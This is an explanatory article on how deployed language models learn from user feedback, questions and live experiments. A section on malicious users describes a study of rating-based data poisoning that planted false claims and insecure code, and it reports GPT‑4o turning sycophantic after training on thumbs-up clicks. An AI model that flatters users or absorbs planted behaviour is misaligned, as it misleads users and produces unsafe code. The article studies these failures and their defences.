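# How deployed language models learn from their users through questions, live experiments and feedback

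## What it means for a deployed model to gather its own data

A deployed language model is one that people use in a live product, such as a chatbot or a code editor. Its developers first train it on large amounts of text, then refine it with examples and ratings, many of them from people they pay. Once the model is in use, its users supply another kind of data by accepting its answers or rephrasing their questions, clicking thumbs up or down, and returning the next day or staying away. A company can use this data to update the product. It can also collect data it lacks by having the product ask users questions or by showing different users different versions of the product.

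A hypothetical assistant answers questions about cooking, and neither the model nor the company behind it can tell whether users want short or long replies. (The problem is real at scale. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post from spring 2025, reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and conceded that "a single default can't capture every preference".) The company has three ways to find out which length users prefer.

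A deployed model can gather data by observing its users through the log the product already keeps. The log contains implicit feedback, meaning behaviour that somebody interprets as a judgement. A comment such as "too long" is easy to interpret, but a user who closes the app may have found the recipe they wanted or given up on it. Comparing long replies with short ones can also mislead, because the model probably wrote its longer replies to harder questions, so the comparison is partly between hard questions and easy ones.

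A deployed model can gather data by asking its users questions. An answer to "do you want shorter replies?" is explicit feedback, a judgement the user gives on purpose, so nobody has to guess the preference from the user's behaviour. But every question takes some of the user's attention, and the data covers only the people who answer.

A deployed model can also run an A/B test, which assigns users at random to two versions of a product and compares the outcomes. For example, half might get short replies and half long ones. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the length of the replies. But half the users get the worse version until the test ends. The result is also an average, so short replies can do better overall even if many users wanted long ones.

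### The stages of the loop

Whichever way the company picks, the model writes a reply and the product records what happened. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), a paper on learning from logged conversations, represents each record as a triple of the user's task, the logged reply and the user's next message. The triple doesn't include the user's reaction to any reply the model did not give. Zhu (2023) calls this partial feedback in *Interactive Machine Learning*, a dissertation on learners that influence their own data. A deployed model's replies therefore also determine what it will have evidence about. If the cooking assistant always writes long replies, a year of logs will contain almost nothing on how users react to short ones.

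Next, somebody has to turn the record into a training signal, which might be a number, a label or a preference between two replies. Suppose a user reads a recipe and writes back "and for six people?" One rule might count the message as a sign of interest, another as a sign that the first reply left something out. The same log may therefore produce different models, depending on the rule.

Then something in the product changes, and the company checks the result and releases it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these stages in unusual detail for one update to GPT‑4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra training signal. It checked the update with tests on fixed datasets, safety evaluations, hands-on sessions with in-house experts and an A/B test on a small number of users. Some of the experts felt that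 the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the test users liked it, and staff launched the update. Within three days OpenAI began to withdraw it because the model had become markedly sycophantic, meaning it tended to tell users what they wanted to hear.

After a release the loop starts again, but the replies that go into the log now come from a different model.

### What can change, and who decides

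"Change something" can mean at least three different things. One is changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Developers save versions of the weights during training, called checkpoints. A new checkpoint normally affects every user the product serves with it.

Another is a stored memory of one user, made up of notes that are kept outside the model and that the product adds to the model's input when they seem relevant. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes controls that let a user correct or delete these notes. A separate setting determines whether the company may also use that person's chats to improve its models. So a user can have ChatGPT remember that she likes short replies without letting OpenAI use her chats to improve its models, or she can allow that use without having ChatGPT remember anything about her.

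The rest is the surrounding product: length limits, the choice of which model answers, and the system prompt (standing instructions placed before each conversation). These are much quicker to change than weights. When OpenAI decided that the GPT‑4o update had gone wrong, it changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the previous checkpoint, which took about 24 hours even though the old weights already existed.

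A reply can also improve without any of this changing. If a user responds to a recipe with "shorter, please", the next answer is shorter because the request is now part of the text the model is working from. As *Different Feedback, Different Updates* points out, the improvement disappears once the feedback is no longer there. Developers who want to keep it have to decide how widely to apply it, and the message rarely makes that clear. "Shorter, please" might apply to this recipe, all recipes, or anything the user reads on a phone, and it is weak evidence of what other people want.

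Whichever part of the system changes, the model, an algorithm around it or the company's staff can decide which data to collect, what to change and whether to release the result, and different parties can make different decisions. For instance, the model may choose to ask the user a question. A bandit algorithm shifts traffic towards better-performing options while it is still learning which they are. For the GPT‑4o update, the company's staff made all the decisions.

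People say that a model "learns from its users" both when its weights change and when the system only stores information about them. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that changes the weights. It takes users' follow-up messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and trains the model towards the reply it would have given had it seen the follow-up first. The conversations had already taken place, so the model did not choose what anyone asked or was shown. ChatGPT's memory, by contrast, selects what to keep about a user but doesn't require any change to the weights. Since April 2025, when OpenAI added a background process that it calls "dreaming", it has been able to make these selections from past chats without being told to remember anything.

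In a third arrangement, GPT‑5 launched with a router that sends each request either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons at more length. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the company trained the router continuously on signals such as when users switched models, which responses they preferred and how often the answers were correct. This learning from live use took place in the router, a small component separate from the models that wrote the replies. Staff still decided which users got the router. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports, citing WIRED, that OpenAI later removed it for free users and those on its $5 plan and gave them a fast model by default.

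Such systems differ in which parts of the loop they control, and many control only one. A model that chose its own questions and then updated its own weights on the answers would control most of them. The essayist Gwern proposes roughly this in *Guardian Angels*, for a model with a single owner.

### Why choosing data can pay

In active learning, the learner chooses which data to obtain, whereas a passive learner takes what arrives. In the standard formal version, which Zhu sets out, an active learner can get a label for any unlabelled example it chooses, and researchers judge the method by how few labels it needs to reach a given accuracy.

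The textbook example is finding a threshold. Suppose, in another invented case, that every cooking question has a complexity score between 0 and 1, and that users want short replies to questions below some score and long replies to questions above it. The company wants to find that score to within 0.01.

If the model collects preferences on questions that arrive at random, it needs on the order of 100 answers. A hundred random points between 0 and 1 lie about 0.01 apart on average, so the nearest "short" and the nearest "long" on either side of the crossover will typically each be about 0.01 from it. Most of the answers are wasted, because once somebody has said "long" at 0.5, another "long" at 0.8 adds nothing.

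Binary search avoids the waste by always asking about the middle of the remaining range. Suppose the true crossover is 0.37. The company asks about a question of complexity 0.5 and hears "long", so the crossover lies below 0.5. It then asks at 0.25 and hears "short", and at 0.375 and hears "long". Each answer halves the range. After seven answers, the range runs from about 0.367 to 0.375, a width of 1/128, which is less than 0.01.

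The gap widens as the required precision gets finer. For a precision of 0.001, random collection needs on the order of 1,000 answers and binary search needs 10. In general, for a precision of ε, the number of labels needed grows as 1/ε for a passive learner but only as log(1/ε) for an active one. In the equivalent form given in *Activized Learning* (2011), binary search needs only log₂(*m*) + 1 labels to match the accuracy a passive method reaches with *m*. The active learner sorts the *m* examples, searches for the point where the labels flip, and infers the remaining labels.

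This is a spectacular saving, and it rests on two assumptions that users do not respect.

It assumes, first, that answers are free of noise. Suppose each answer has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, because the user misread the question or tapped the wrong button. The chance that all seven are right is then 0.9⁷, or about 48%. If the first answer is wrong, the search discards the half of the range that holds the crossover and never goes back to it. Putting each question to five people and taking the majority answer raises the chance of seven correct verdicts to about 94%, but requires 35 answers. That would still be far fewer than the passive learner needs, since it also needs extra answers when they are noisy.

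But a flat one in ten is an optimistic assumption. Users far from the crossover have clear preferences, while users close to it hardly care, so their answers are nearly random, and binary search asks most of its questions there. Zhu notes that active learning's exponential advantage typically appears only when the rule is fairly simple and the noise is favourable, for example when every answer is better than a coin flip by some fixed margin. A classical result shows that when the noise is heavy enough, active learning gains nothing over passive learning. Zhu's solution is to let the learner abstain on uncertain cases, with a penalty slightly smaller than that for a random guess, which restores the exponential advantage without assuming low noise. The cooking assistant would then give up on questions that split users evenly and put its effort elsewhere.

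The other assumption is that the rule is known to have one fixed crossover that is the same for everybody. Users differ from each other, and the same person may want three lines on a phone while cooking and a full page on a Sunday afternoon. Perhaps beginners also want long replies to very simple questions, so that the preference goes from long to short and back to long. Binary search would then still report a single crossover to two decimal places, even though there isn't just one. Its seven answers would not reveal the mistake, but a hundred random answers probably would.

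The formal learner can request a label for 0.375 at any time, but a deployed assistant has to wait until a user asks a question of about that complexity, or pose a hypothetical one to a user who came for something else and may ignore it. Needing seven labels instead of a hundred is therefore a best case. The actual advantage depends on how noisy users' answers are and how good the guess about the form of the rule was.

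### Releasing every few months, or every few hours

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train a model's weights on users' reactions. In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability in each situation. The cooking assistant's policy might give a 70% chance of a long reply to a question about risotto. The reward is a number assigned to a response, say 1 if the user saves the recipe and 0 otherwise. To raise the average reward, training makes responses that earned a high reward more likely and the others less likely.

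On-policy data are data produced by the same version of the model that is being trained. They matter because every update makes the existing log a little out of date. For example, if training has moved the assistant towards short replies, a log of users' reactions to long replies no longer matches its behaviour, and developers can collect reactions to the new version only by deploying it.

Most developers have not worked at that pace. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT‑4o in ChatGPT in the year to May 2025. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) still describes the prevailing practice as offline training on human-written examples or in simulated environments, prepared in advance. It argues for a loop in which experience from deployment updates the model, because no prepared dataset can cover everything users will bring.

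A few products already run something like that loop. The code editor Cursor is the best documented. Jain (2025) reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that releasing a checkpoint of its autocomplete model and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a full cycle of its coding agent, including automated tests, takes about five hours. A short cycle keeps the data close to on-policy, but it leaves little time for anyone to notice a problem that the automated tests miss. OpenAI's staff watched the faulty GPT‑4o update for two days after its release before they were sure that something was wrong, and a five-hour cycle can put out nine new checkpoints in that time.

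## What user feedback measures and how it can be corrupted

The quality of the signals limits how well a training loop that runs every few hours can work. Each signal records something a user did, which could have causes other than the user's opinion of the reply.

### What each signal records

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single reply, and users usually give it within seconds of reading. Most users never rate replies at all, and *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason why good preference data are expensive. In OpenAI's experience, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but it doesn't show what. The cooking assistant may have got the oven temperature wrong, or the user may have disliked its tone. People click thumbs-up before they have cooked anything, so it rewards recipes that look good. It can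 also reward flattery.

In a side-by-side choice, the product shows two replies to the same question and the user picks one. The company decides how often to ask and gets the user's choice immediately. Because one person judges both replies, a harsh rater or a hard question affects both equally. But users may have to pick even when both replies are bad, and they may choose the longer one, the one on the left, or whichever lets them dismiss the request fastest.

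Acceptance means the user takes what the model offers, for instance by pressing Tab in a code editor or copying a recipe. The product can record this for nearly every suggestion, within seconds and without interrupting the user. But a programmer may accept a suggestion just to read it properly, then delete it. Non-acceptance is even harder to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that no click, copy or skip definitely shows that a user disliked a response. Someone who didn't copy the recipe may have disliked it, or may simply have remembered it.

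If the user edits the text, the product can record which words they replaced and what they wrote instead. This gives developers far more information than a click, and they can use it in training. Edits arrive over minutes or hours, and only when the user works on the text inside the product. If someone pastes a recipe into an email and rewrites it there, the product doesn't record the changes. An edit may also reflect a change of mind or circumstances rather than a mistake in the text. Someone who replaces cream with yoghurt may be correcting the recipe or may have no cream.

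Cursor checks whether its coding agent's edits persist in the user's codebase. Persistence is better evidence than acceptance because the user has had time to run the code, but somebody has to decide how long to wait before checking. Bad code can persist because nobody looked at it again, and a team may delete good code when it drops a feature. Jackson and colleagues report that an updated version of the agent raised persistence by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13% in an A/B test. The update also cut waiting times by 10.3%, so some users may have complained less just because they waited less. The agent currently gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will be judging finished work.

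Follow-ups that repeat a request or show annoyance provide quick feedback because they come in the user's next message, and they are common in long conversations. "I said no nuts" is easy to interpret, but "Could you make it without nuts?" may be a complaint or a new request. A user who rephrases a question may also be fixing their own unclear wording.

Abandonment is the most plentiful signal, because every conversation ends, but it is probably the least informative. The developer has to count the user as gone after some period of silence, say 30 minutes. That silence could mean the user got what they needed, gave up, or was interrupted.

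Return visits take days or weeks to measure. By the time a user comes back, they may have read dozens of replies, so the visit is evidence about the product as a whole but only weak evidence about any single reply. People also come back out of habit, because their employer pays for the product, or because the last answer was bad and they need another.

Chang and colleagues collected 1,336 multi-turn questions from 59 paid workers and recorded their mouse movements and, through their webcams, where on the screen they looked. They used the data to train a reward model, which predicts which responses people prefer. The model was right 55% of the time using the text alone, barely better than chance, and 64% of the time when it also used the mouse and gaze data. However, paid workers may read differently from people using a chatbot for their own purposes, and few users are likely to leave a webcam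 on for a chatbot's developers.

### Who gives feedback, and who has already left

Suppose the cooking assistant sends 1,000 replies in a day and users like 800 of them. If 1% of satisfied users click thumbs-up and 10% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, the company receives 8 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. Only 29% of the ratings are positive, although users liked 80% of the replies. The company then adds a cheerful closing line that prompts 4% of satisfied users to click instead of 1%. The positive share of ratings rises to 62%, even though users like the recipes no more than before.

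Wang and colleagues treat this as a general problem of implicit feedback. Some replies are more likely than others to draw a reaction, so silence can mean different things after different replies. Their method, ImplicitRM, sorts the records into four hidden groups and trains a reward model with an objective that is unbiased in theory. They report that it improves accuracy across several models and datasets. Any such correction depends on assumptions about why people react, which a company can't easily check for people who never react. Reweighting the log also can't reveal how people would react to a reply that the product has never shown.

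The group giving feedback also changes over time. In another invented case, 100 people rate the assistant every month. Sixty like long replies and give it five stars, and forty want short ones and give it two, so the average is 3.8. An update then makes the replies even longer. Thirty of the people who wanted short replies leave, and the ten who stay drop their rating to one star. Half of the sixty who like long replies find the new ones a little too long and drop to four stars. The average of the remaining 70 ratings is 4.0.

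The score rose even though no one raised their rating. If the company compared the same 70 people before and after the update, it would see their average fall from 4.57 to 4.0. That comparison would still leave out the 30 unhappiest users, who left.

### Feedback inside ordinary conversations

Because so few people click feedback buttons, researchers have looked for feedback in what users write anyway, mostly using two public collections of conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M holds a million conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. WildChat holds conversations from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs, so its conversations are closer to everyday use.

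For *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) first hand-labelled 300 multi-turn conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. After they removed those that were offensive or not in English, 223 remained, of which 77 contained feedback, with 101 cases in all. In 37 cases the user repeated or rephrased the request, in 31 the user told the model it was wrong, and in 24 the user asked for something that was missing. Only nine were positive, perhaps because users gain nothing by thanking a model but may get a better answer by correcting it.

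A language model then searched the full collection for feedback. About two-thirds of the conversations were too short to contain a follow-up, so this approach misses everybody who asks one question and leaves. The rest yielded 173,859 examples, many of them wrong. On the hand-labelled sample, the model flagged 134 passages, of which 58 were real feedback, and missed another 43.

In their main training test, Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned three small base models, not yet trained for conversation, on 8,448 examples of positive feedback. A human judge preferred the fine-tuned models to the originals in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. But when they trained the largest model on the same number of randomly chosen chats, GPT-4 preferred it to the original 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the model trained on praised replies. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from training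 on any chat data.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, agree that feedback is common. They labelled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations. In a random sample of 34 from WildChat, 30 of the second user messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages they counted from the fifth turn on. In both the WildChat and LMSYS data, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and in LMSYS many came from people trying to get a model to ignore its safety rules. These users thank the model when it gives in, so a developer who rewards all praise will sometimes reward the model for breaking those rules.

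Their training results are much less encouraging. Liu and colleagues took replies that had drawn complaints and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new ones, either with or without seeing the complaint. They then trained two smaller models on the new replies. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, the smaller models usually scored higher when GPT-4o-mini had seen the complaint. With WildChat data, for example, Mistral-7B scored 6.3 with the complaint and 5.8 without it. On WildBench, which has longer and harder questions from real users, the same model scored 31.8 with the complaint and 51.7 without it. Its best WildBench score, 56.2, came when they ignored feedback and trained it on GPT-4o-mini's answers to random questions.

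These results conflict less than the two papers' titles suggest, because the comparisons differ. Don-Yehiya and colleagues mainly compared their models with untrained ones, which almost any chat data would improve. Liu and colleagues compared theirs with models trained on a stronger model's fresh answers. That baseline is hard to beat, and the complaints can add less to it because many of them concern mistakes that GPT-4o-mini would probably not have made.

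A reply that fits what the user wanted can look worse to a judge who doesn't know what that was. On LMSYS data, a reward model compared rewrites informed by the user's complaint with rewrites that weren't. It chose the informed rewrite in 19% of cases when it was given only the original question, and in 48% when it was also given the complaint.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) based their reply to Liu and colleagues on this point in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They took 500 good answers and made four faulty versions of each, with a different kind of error in each version, such as swapping a cause with its effect. They then had two models revise the 2,000 faulty answers with and without feedback on how to fix the error. The larger model fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without, while the smaller fixed 77.9% and 42.7%. In a follow-up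 test, telling the models only that something was wrong, which is about as much information as a thumbs-down contains, added 3.4 percentage points for the larger model and 10.3 for the smaller.

They then picked out the cases in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a strong language model which revision was better. For the larger model's revisions, the judge chose the corrected answer 54.6% of the time. On real conversations, the figure was 34%. If language models are this poor at recognising the benefit of feedback, earlier studies that relied on them as judges may have underestimated it.

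The case is strong for the planted errors and weaker for real users. In the real conversations, a revision counted as a success if it did what the user's feedback asked for, so revisions written with that feedback in view had an advantage. Human checks agreed well with the automatic verdicts on the planted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly on the real conversations (0.24). The study also measured only whether feedback helps to repair the answer it refers to, without training any model, and such a repair may not help anyone else. A filter that Don-Yehiya and colleagues applied to the real feedback classified only 47.9% of it as applicable to every user who asks the same question. Their example of the rest is a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan.

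*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* does train on follow-ups, with mostly small gains. After training on 14,000 conversations, the open model Qwen3-8B went from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions. Those conversations came from the roughly 3% of WildChat that other researchers had kept after filtering for signs of feedback. With 14,000 random conversations, the gains shrank to 1.4 and 0.6 points, and the model got slightly worse at hard maths and coding questions. It is still encouraging that noisy data did so little damage, which may be partly because follow-ups unrelated to the previous reply produced almost no change in the model. But a language model judges AlpacaEval, so the doubts about such judges apply here too. The method also cannot, by itself, distinguish an honest correction from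 a malicious one.

### Users who mislead on purpose

The best-known case of malicious users involves Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day, users had got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. In some posts, Tay was just repeating what people told it to repeat, so the episode is weaker evidence about learning than its reputation suggests. It did show how quickly a public chatbot can attract people who want to make it misbehave.

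*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether software could separate such trolls from helpful users. In its benchmark, simulated users label messages as safe or unsafe, and a classifier learns from the labels. When every user is honest, the classifier mislabels 4% of new messages. When half are trolls who give the wrong label 80% of the time, it mislabels 31%.

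Their filters train a model on part of the data and use it to check users' labels on the rest. One filter removes each label that differs from the model's prediction, another removes every label from a user whose labels differ too often, and a combined filter does both. The table shows the classifier's error rate after each filter. The last column covers users whom Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, who submit only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise and label all of them safe.

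| Filter | All users honest | Half ordinary trolls | Half gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Remove exactly the troll data | 4% | 8% | 5% |

A user's record is useful, since the combined filter came within four points of what perfect knowledge would achieve against ordinary trolls. Against gaslight trolls, all three filters made things worse. Ju and colleagues also tested a filter on data from the public release of the chatbot BlenderBot 3. It scored each message partly on the same user's other messages, and it identified bad messages better than a filter that looked at each message alone. Crowdworkers had rated 31% of the human messages in that data as poor quality, so the problem also occurs outside simulations.

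Ju and colleagues assumed that trolls are numerous, whereas *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied what a single user could do with only prompts and ratings. Broadly, the attacker gets the model to produce a false claim some of the time and gives a positive rating only when it does. The researchers simulated the resulting dataset, with 200 poisoned ratings among 2,000, and trained an open model with 7 billion parameters on it. The model picked a false claim about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and in 51% to 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so routine benchmarks would not have exposed the attack.

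False ratings can change a model's behavior even when honest ones far outnumber them. In a test with false financial headlines, Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 honest ones, and the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poisoning. The absolute number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, probably because honest ratings are about other things, such as recipes or homework, and so don't contradict a false claim about the stock market.

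The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. With ordinary amounts of poisoned data, the invented animal and the false headlines did not carry over to open-ended answers, and even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16% of the answers repeated the planted claim. Insecure code was a worrying exception, since the original 200 poisoned examples were enough to put the planted weakness in 60% of the model's open-ended solutions. A model can already write such code both safely and unsafely, so the ratings only have to make the unsafe version more likely. The effect was also much smaller with a second training method, at about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in open-ended answers.

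These results come from small open models in a simulated pipeline, and Hillel and colleagues did not test any defences. Commercial systems may well have safeguards that outsiders can't examine.

### Defences, and the honest users they silence

The simplest defence is to limit how many of each user's ratings count. With a limit of five, an attacker who needs 200 ratings would have to control 40 accounts. The limit does not harm most users, but it can hurt small groups. Suppose four people rate many of the cooking assistant's Welsh replies because the replies are often bad. Only 20 of their ratings would count, perhaps too few to change anything, while thousands of English speakers would each contribute five.

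A company can also ignore a rating until several unrelated users agree with it. This would stop a lone attacker pushing a claim nobody else has made, but not an organised group like the one that targeted Tay. It would also delay or discard honest feedback on anything rare. If only one user has a particular allergy and reports that a recipe is dangerous for people who have it, nobody else will confirm the report.

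Outlier checks, such as the filters of Ju and colleagues, look for users or ratings that don't fit the general pattern. In the test with ordinary trolls, only 54% of the labels that their combined filter removed were troll labels, and the rest were sound. They didn't examine which honest users' labels were removed, but the method treats disagreement as a sign of trolling, and people with unusual needs or views disagree more often. For example, a user with coeliac disease who marks down every recipe containing flour would look a lot like a troll.

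An outlier check can also flag a sudden burst of ratings in favour of one claim that the model classifies as false. The burst could be an attack, or it could come from honest users correcting the model because the world has changed since its training.

Statistics alone can't separate those two cases, so somebody has to look at the claim itself. Ju and colleagues mention that committed users could share this work by judging suspicious contributions, much as Wikipedia's editors deal with vandalism, but they did not test the idea.

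## Choosing which questions to ask users

Every question takes some of a user's attention, so a company needs a way to decide whether a question is worth asking and which of several is best.

### What an answer is worth

The standard measure of a question's value is expected information gain, which the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956. It is the amount by which an answer should, on average, reduce uncertainty about what the user wants. Entropy measures that uncertainty in bits as −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of the user's i-th possible wish. The entropy is 1 bit when there are two equally likely wishes and 0 when the user's wish is certain.

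Suppose the cooking assistant estimates that a new user is equally likely to want short or long replies. It asks which they prefer, and users answer such questions correctly 90% of the time. If the user says "short", the probability that they want short replies rises from 50% to 90%, and the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47. The answer "long" lowers the entropy by the same amount, so the question yields 0.53 bits of information.

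Now suppose that past chats have already made the assistant 95% sure that the user wants short replies. The entropy starts at 0.29 bits. There is an 86% chance that the user will say "short", which raises the probability that they want short replies to 99.4%, and a 14% chance that they will say "long", which lowers it to 68%. The entropy after the answer averages 0.17 bits, so the question provides about 0.12 bits of information. But short replies remain the better choice after either answer, so asking takes the user's time without changing what the assistant writes.

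The value of a question depends on the assistant's decision as well as its uncertainty. Let U(a, w) be how good action *a* is for a user with wish *w*. Without asking, the best score the assistant can expect is maxₐ E[U(a, w)]. If it asks, it can choose a different action after each answer *y*, so its best expected score is the average of maxₐ E[U(a, w) | y] over the possible answers. The value of the question is the second score minus the first. It is never negative, because the assistant can ignore the answer, and it is zero if the same action is best after every answer.

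If a reply of the right length scores 1 point and any other scores 0, asking the new user raises the expected score by 0.4 points, from 0.5 to 0.9. Asking the familiar user leaves the expected score at 0.95. The model should therefore ask when the expected improvement in its decision is greater than the burden on the user, measured in the same points.

Stakes matter as much as uncertainty. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a dinner guest is vegetarian. Suggesting a meat recipe for a vegetarian loses 20 points, while suggesting a vegetarian recipe for a meat-eater loses only 1. Without asking, the assistant should suggest a vegetarian recipe, with an expected loss of 0.95 points. If it asks, and the answer is again right 90% of the time, the expected loss drops to about 0.2. The probabilities and the information gain of 0.12 bits are the same as for the familiar user, but this question is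 worth about 0.75 points.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to agents, models that carry out tasks for a user. Its agent compares the expected gain from a question with the mental effort the question demands, so developers don't have to tune a confidence threshold for each task. In tests on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, the agent matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives. It led by up to 1.36 utility points when questions carried a high penalty.

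### How a language model scores its questions

All this assumes that the assistant has a list of possible wishes with a probability for each. A language model has to produce that list itself. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, describe a method that does so afresh before each question:

1. The model writes a varied list of things the user might want and discards any that conflict with the user's earlier answers. It treats the rest as equally likely.
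2. It proposes several multiple-choice questions.
3. For each question, it takes every wish on the list in turn and estimates how likely a user with that wish would be to give each answer.
4. It calculates the expected information gain of each question and asks the one with the highest.

The information an answer gives about the wish equals the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the wish were known. In the example of the new user, the answer is equally likely to be "short" or "long" (1 bit), and knowing the wish would leave 0.47 bits because users sometimes answer wrongly, so the gain is again 0.53 bits. Calculating the gain this way suits language models because they give more sensible probabilities for a choice among a few answers than for a whole paragraph about someone's tastes.

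Several earlier methods left out the subtraction and chose the question whose answer was hardest to predict. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the problem with a system meant to learn a user's taste in films. These methods could choose a question about the user's favourite ice cream, because the system can't predict the answer. But knowing the user's taste in films wouldn't help it predict the answer, so the answer gives no information about that taste.

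They tested the method mainly on 20 Questions, a game in which the player tries to identify a hidden target by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. Each of three categories had 100 targets, and a language model that knew the target answered the questions. Across six models, the method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply telling the model to ask good questions. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, including those for versions of the method with one part removed.

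| How GPT-4o chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked whatever it thought best | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Full method | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| Without the subtraction | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| Own judgement in place of the calculation | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Unfiltered guesses about the target | 25% | 52% | 19% |

The last row is the most surprising. GPT-4o kept proposing targets that earlier answers had ruled out, even though it could see all those answers. Calculating the best question from this faulty list of targets often worked worse than not calculating at all. The fourth row matters for anyone hoping to get the same effect with a prompt. When the model was asked to pick the most informative of the same candidate questions, it picked noticeably worse ones than the calculation did.

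The method is very well suited to a game with a definite target. Choudhury and colleagues also tested it on a task closer to a product, in which the model asked a user five multiple-choice questions about their taste in films and then recommended ten. A language model played the 200 users from written profiles and rated the recommendations. The full method still did best, but its lead was smaller than in the game, and without the subtraction it did no better than ordinary prompting.

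The method is also slow, since it has to generate possible wishes and simulate answers at every turn. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) moves that work into training. The researchers trained two small open models on 20 Questions, rewarding them for informative questions as well as for finding the target. The trained models asked questions as quickly as before training, 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM.

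Training more than doubled the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate, but raised the 14-billion-parameter model's by only 4.2 points on animals and 1.8 on plants. The skill transferred weakly to simulated medical consultations, where the smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6% and it committed to a wrong diagnosis less often. The larger model's performance there barely changed.

Hartmann and colleagues also found that BED-LLM made the larger model worse at guessing animals. In Choudhury and colleagues' original tests, it didn't lower the success rate in any of the 18 combinations of model and category. Model size probably isn't the reason, because in those tests BED-LLM raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on animals from 8% to 63%. Hartmann and colleagues used a reimplementation, so differences in the code may explain the result. Whatever the cause, developers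 can't assume that the published gains will hold for a different model.

Another successor rewards a question by how much the answer raises the probability the model assigns to the user's true goal. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses this measure for agents that operate software tools. In its example, a tool call fails because the user left something out, and the agent then asks a question. The measure requires the true goal, which a developer has in a training set but not in a live conversation.

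### What happened when people answered

These tests used simulated users, who never get bored or quit. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, questioned real people. In their framework, GATE, a language model asks a user free-form questions and infers from the answers what the user wants. They concluded that this could capture preferences "(sometimes) more accurately and with less effort" than having people label examples or write their own instructions. GATE relied on simple prompting, and Li and colleagues suggested adding an explicit measure of uncertainty, which is roughly what BED-LLM later did.

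The best evidence from people since then comes from *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025). They argue that ordinary training discourages questions because it rewards each reply on its own, before the user's answer can make a question useful. In their training, a language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns after each candidate reply. The reward depends on how well the task turns out, how much text the user has to read and write, and another model's rating of how engaging the conversation is. A question therefore earns a high reward if the answer leads to a better result, so the reward is closer to the question's value than to its information gain.

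The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and compared it with the same model only told to ask clarifying questions. In simulated conversations, the best trained version for maths gave correct answers 16.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the model that was only told to ask. Code passed its tests 13% of the time, up from 11%.

In the user study, 201 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, each wrote a document with one of three randomly chosen assistants: the original model, the model told to ask questions, or CollabLLM. Wu and colleagues report a 17.6% rise in satisfaction with CollabLLM. People also finished 10.4% sooner than with the original model and 15.6% sooner than with the model told to ask questions, which often asked needless ones. One participant complained it "asked me the same questions over and over". Telling a model to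 ask more questions can therefore make it slower to use than one that hardly asks any.

The study can't show how many questions an ordinary user would tolerate, because its participants were paid $10 per conversation and had to stay for at least eight turns. An ordinary user can leave as soon as a question annoys them.

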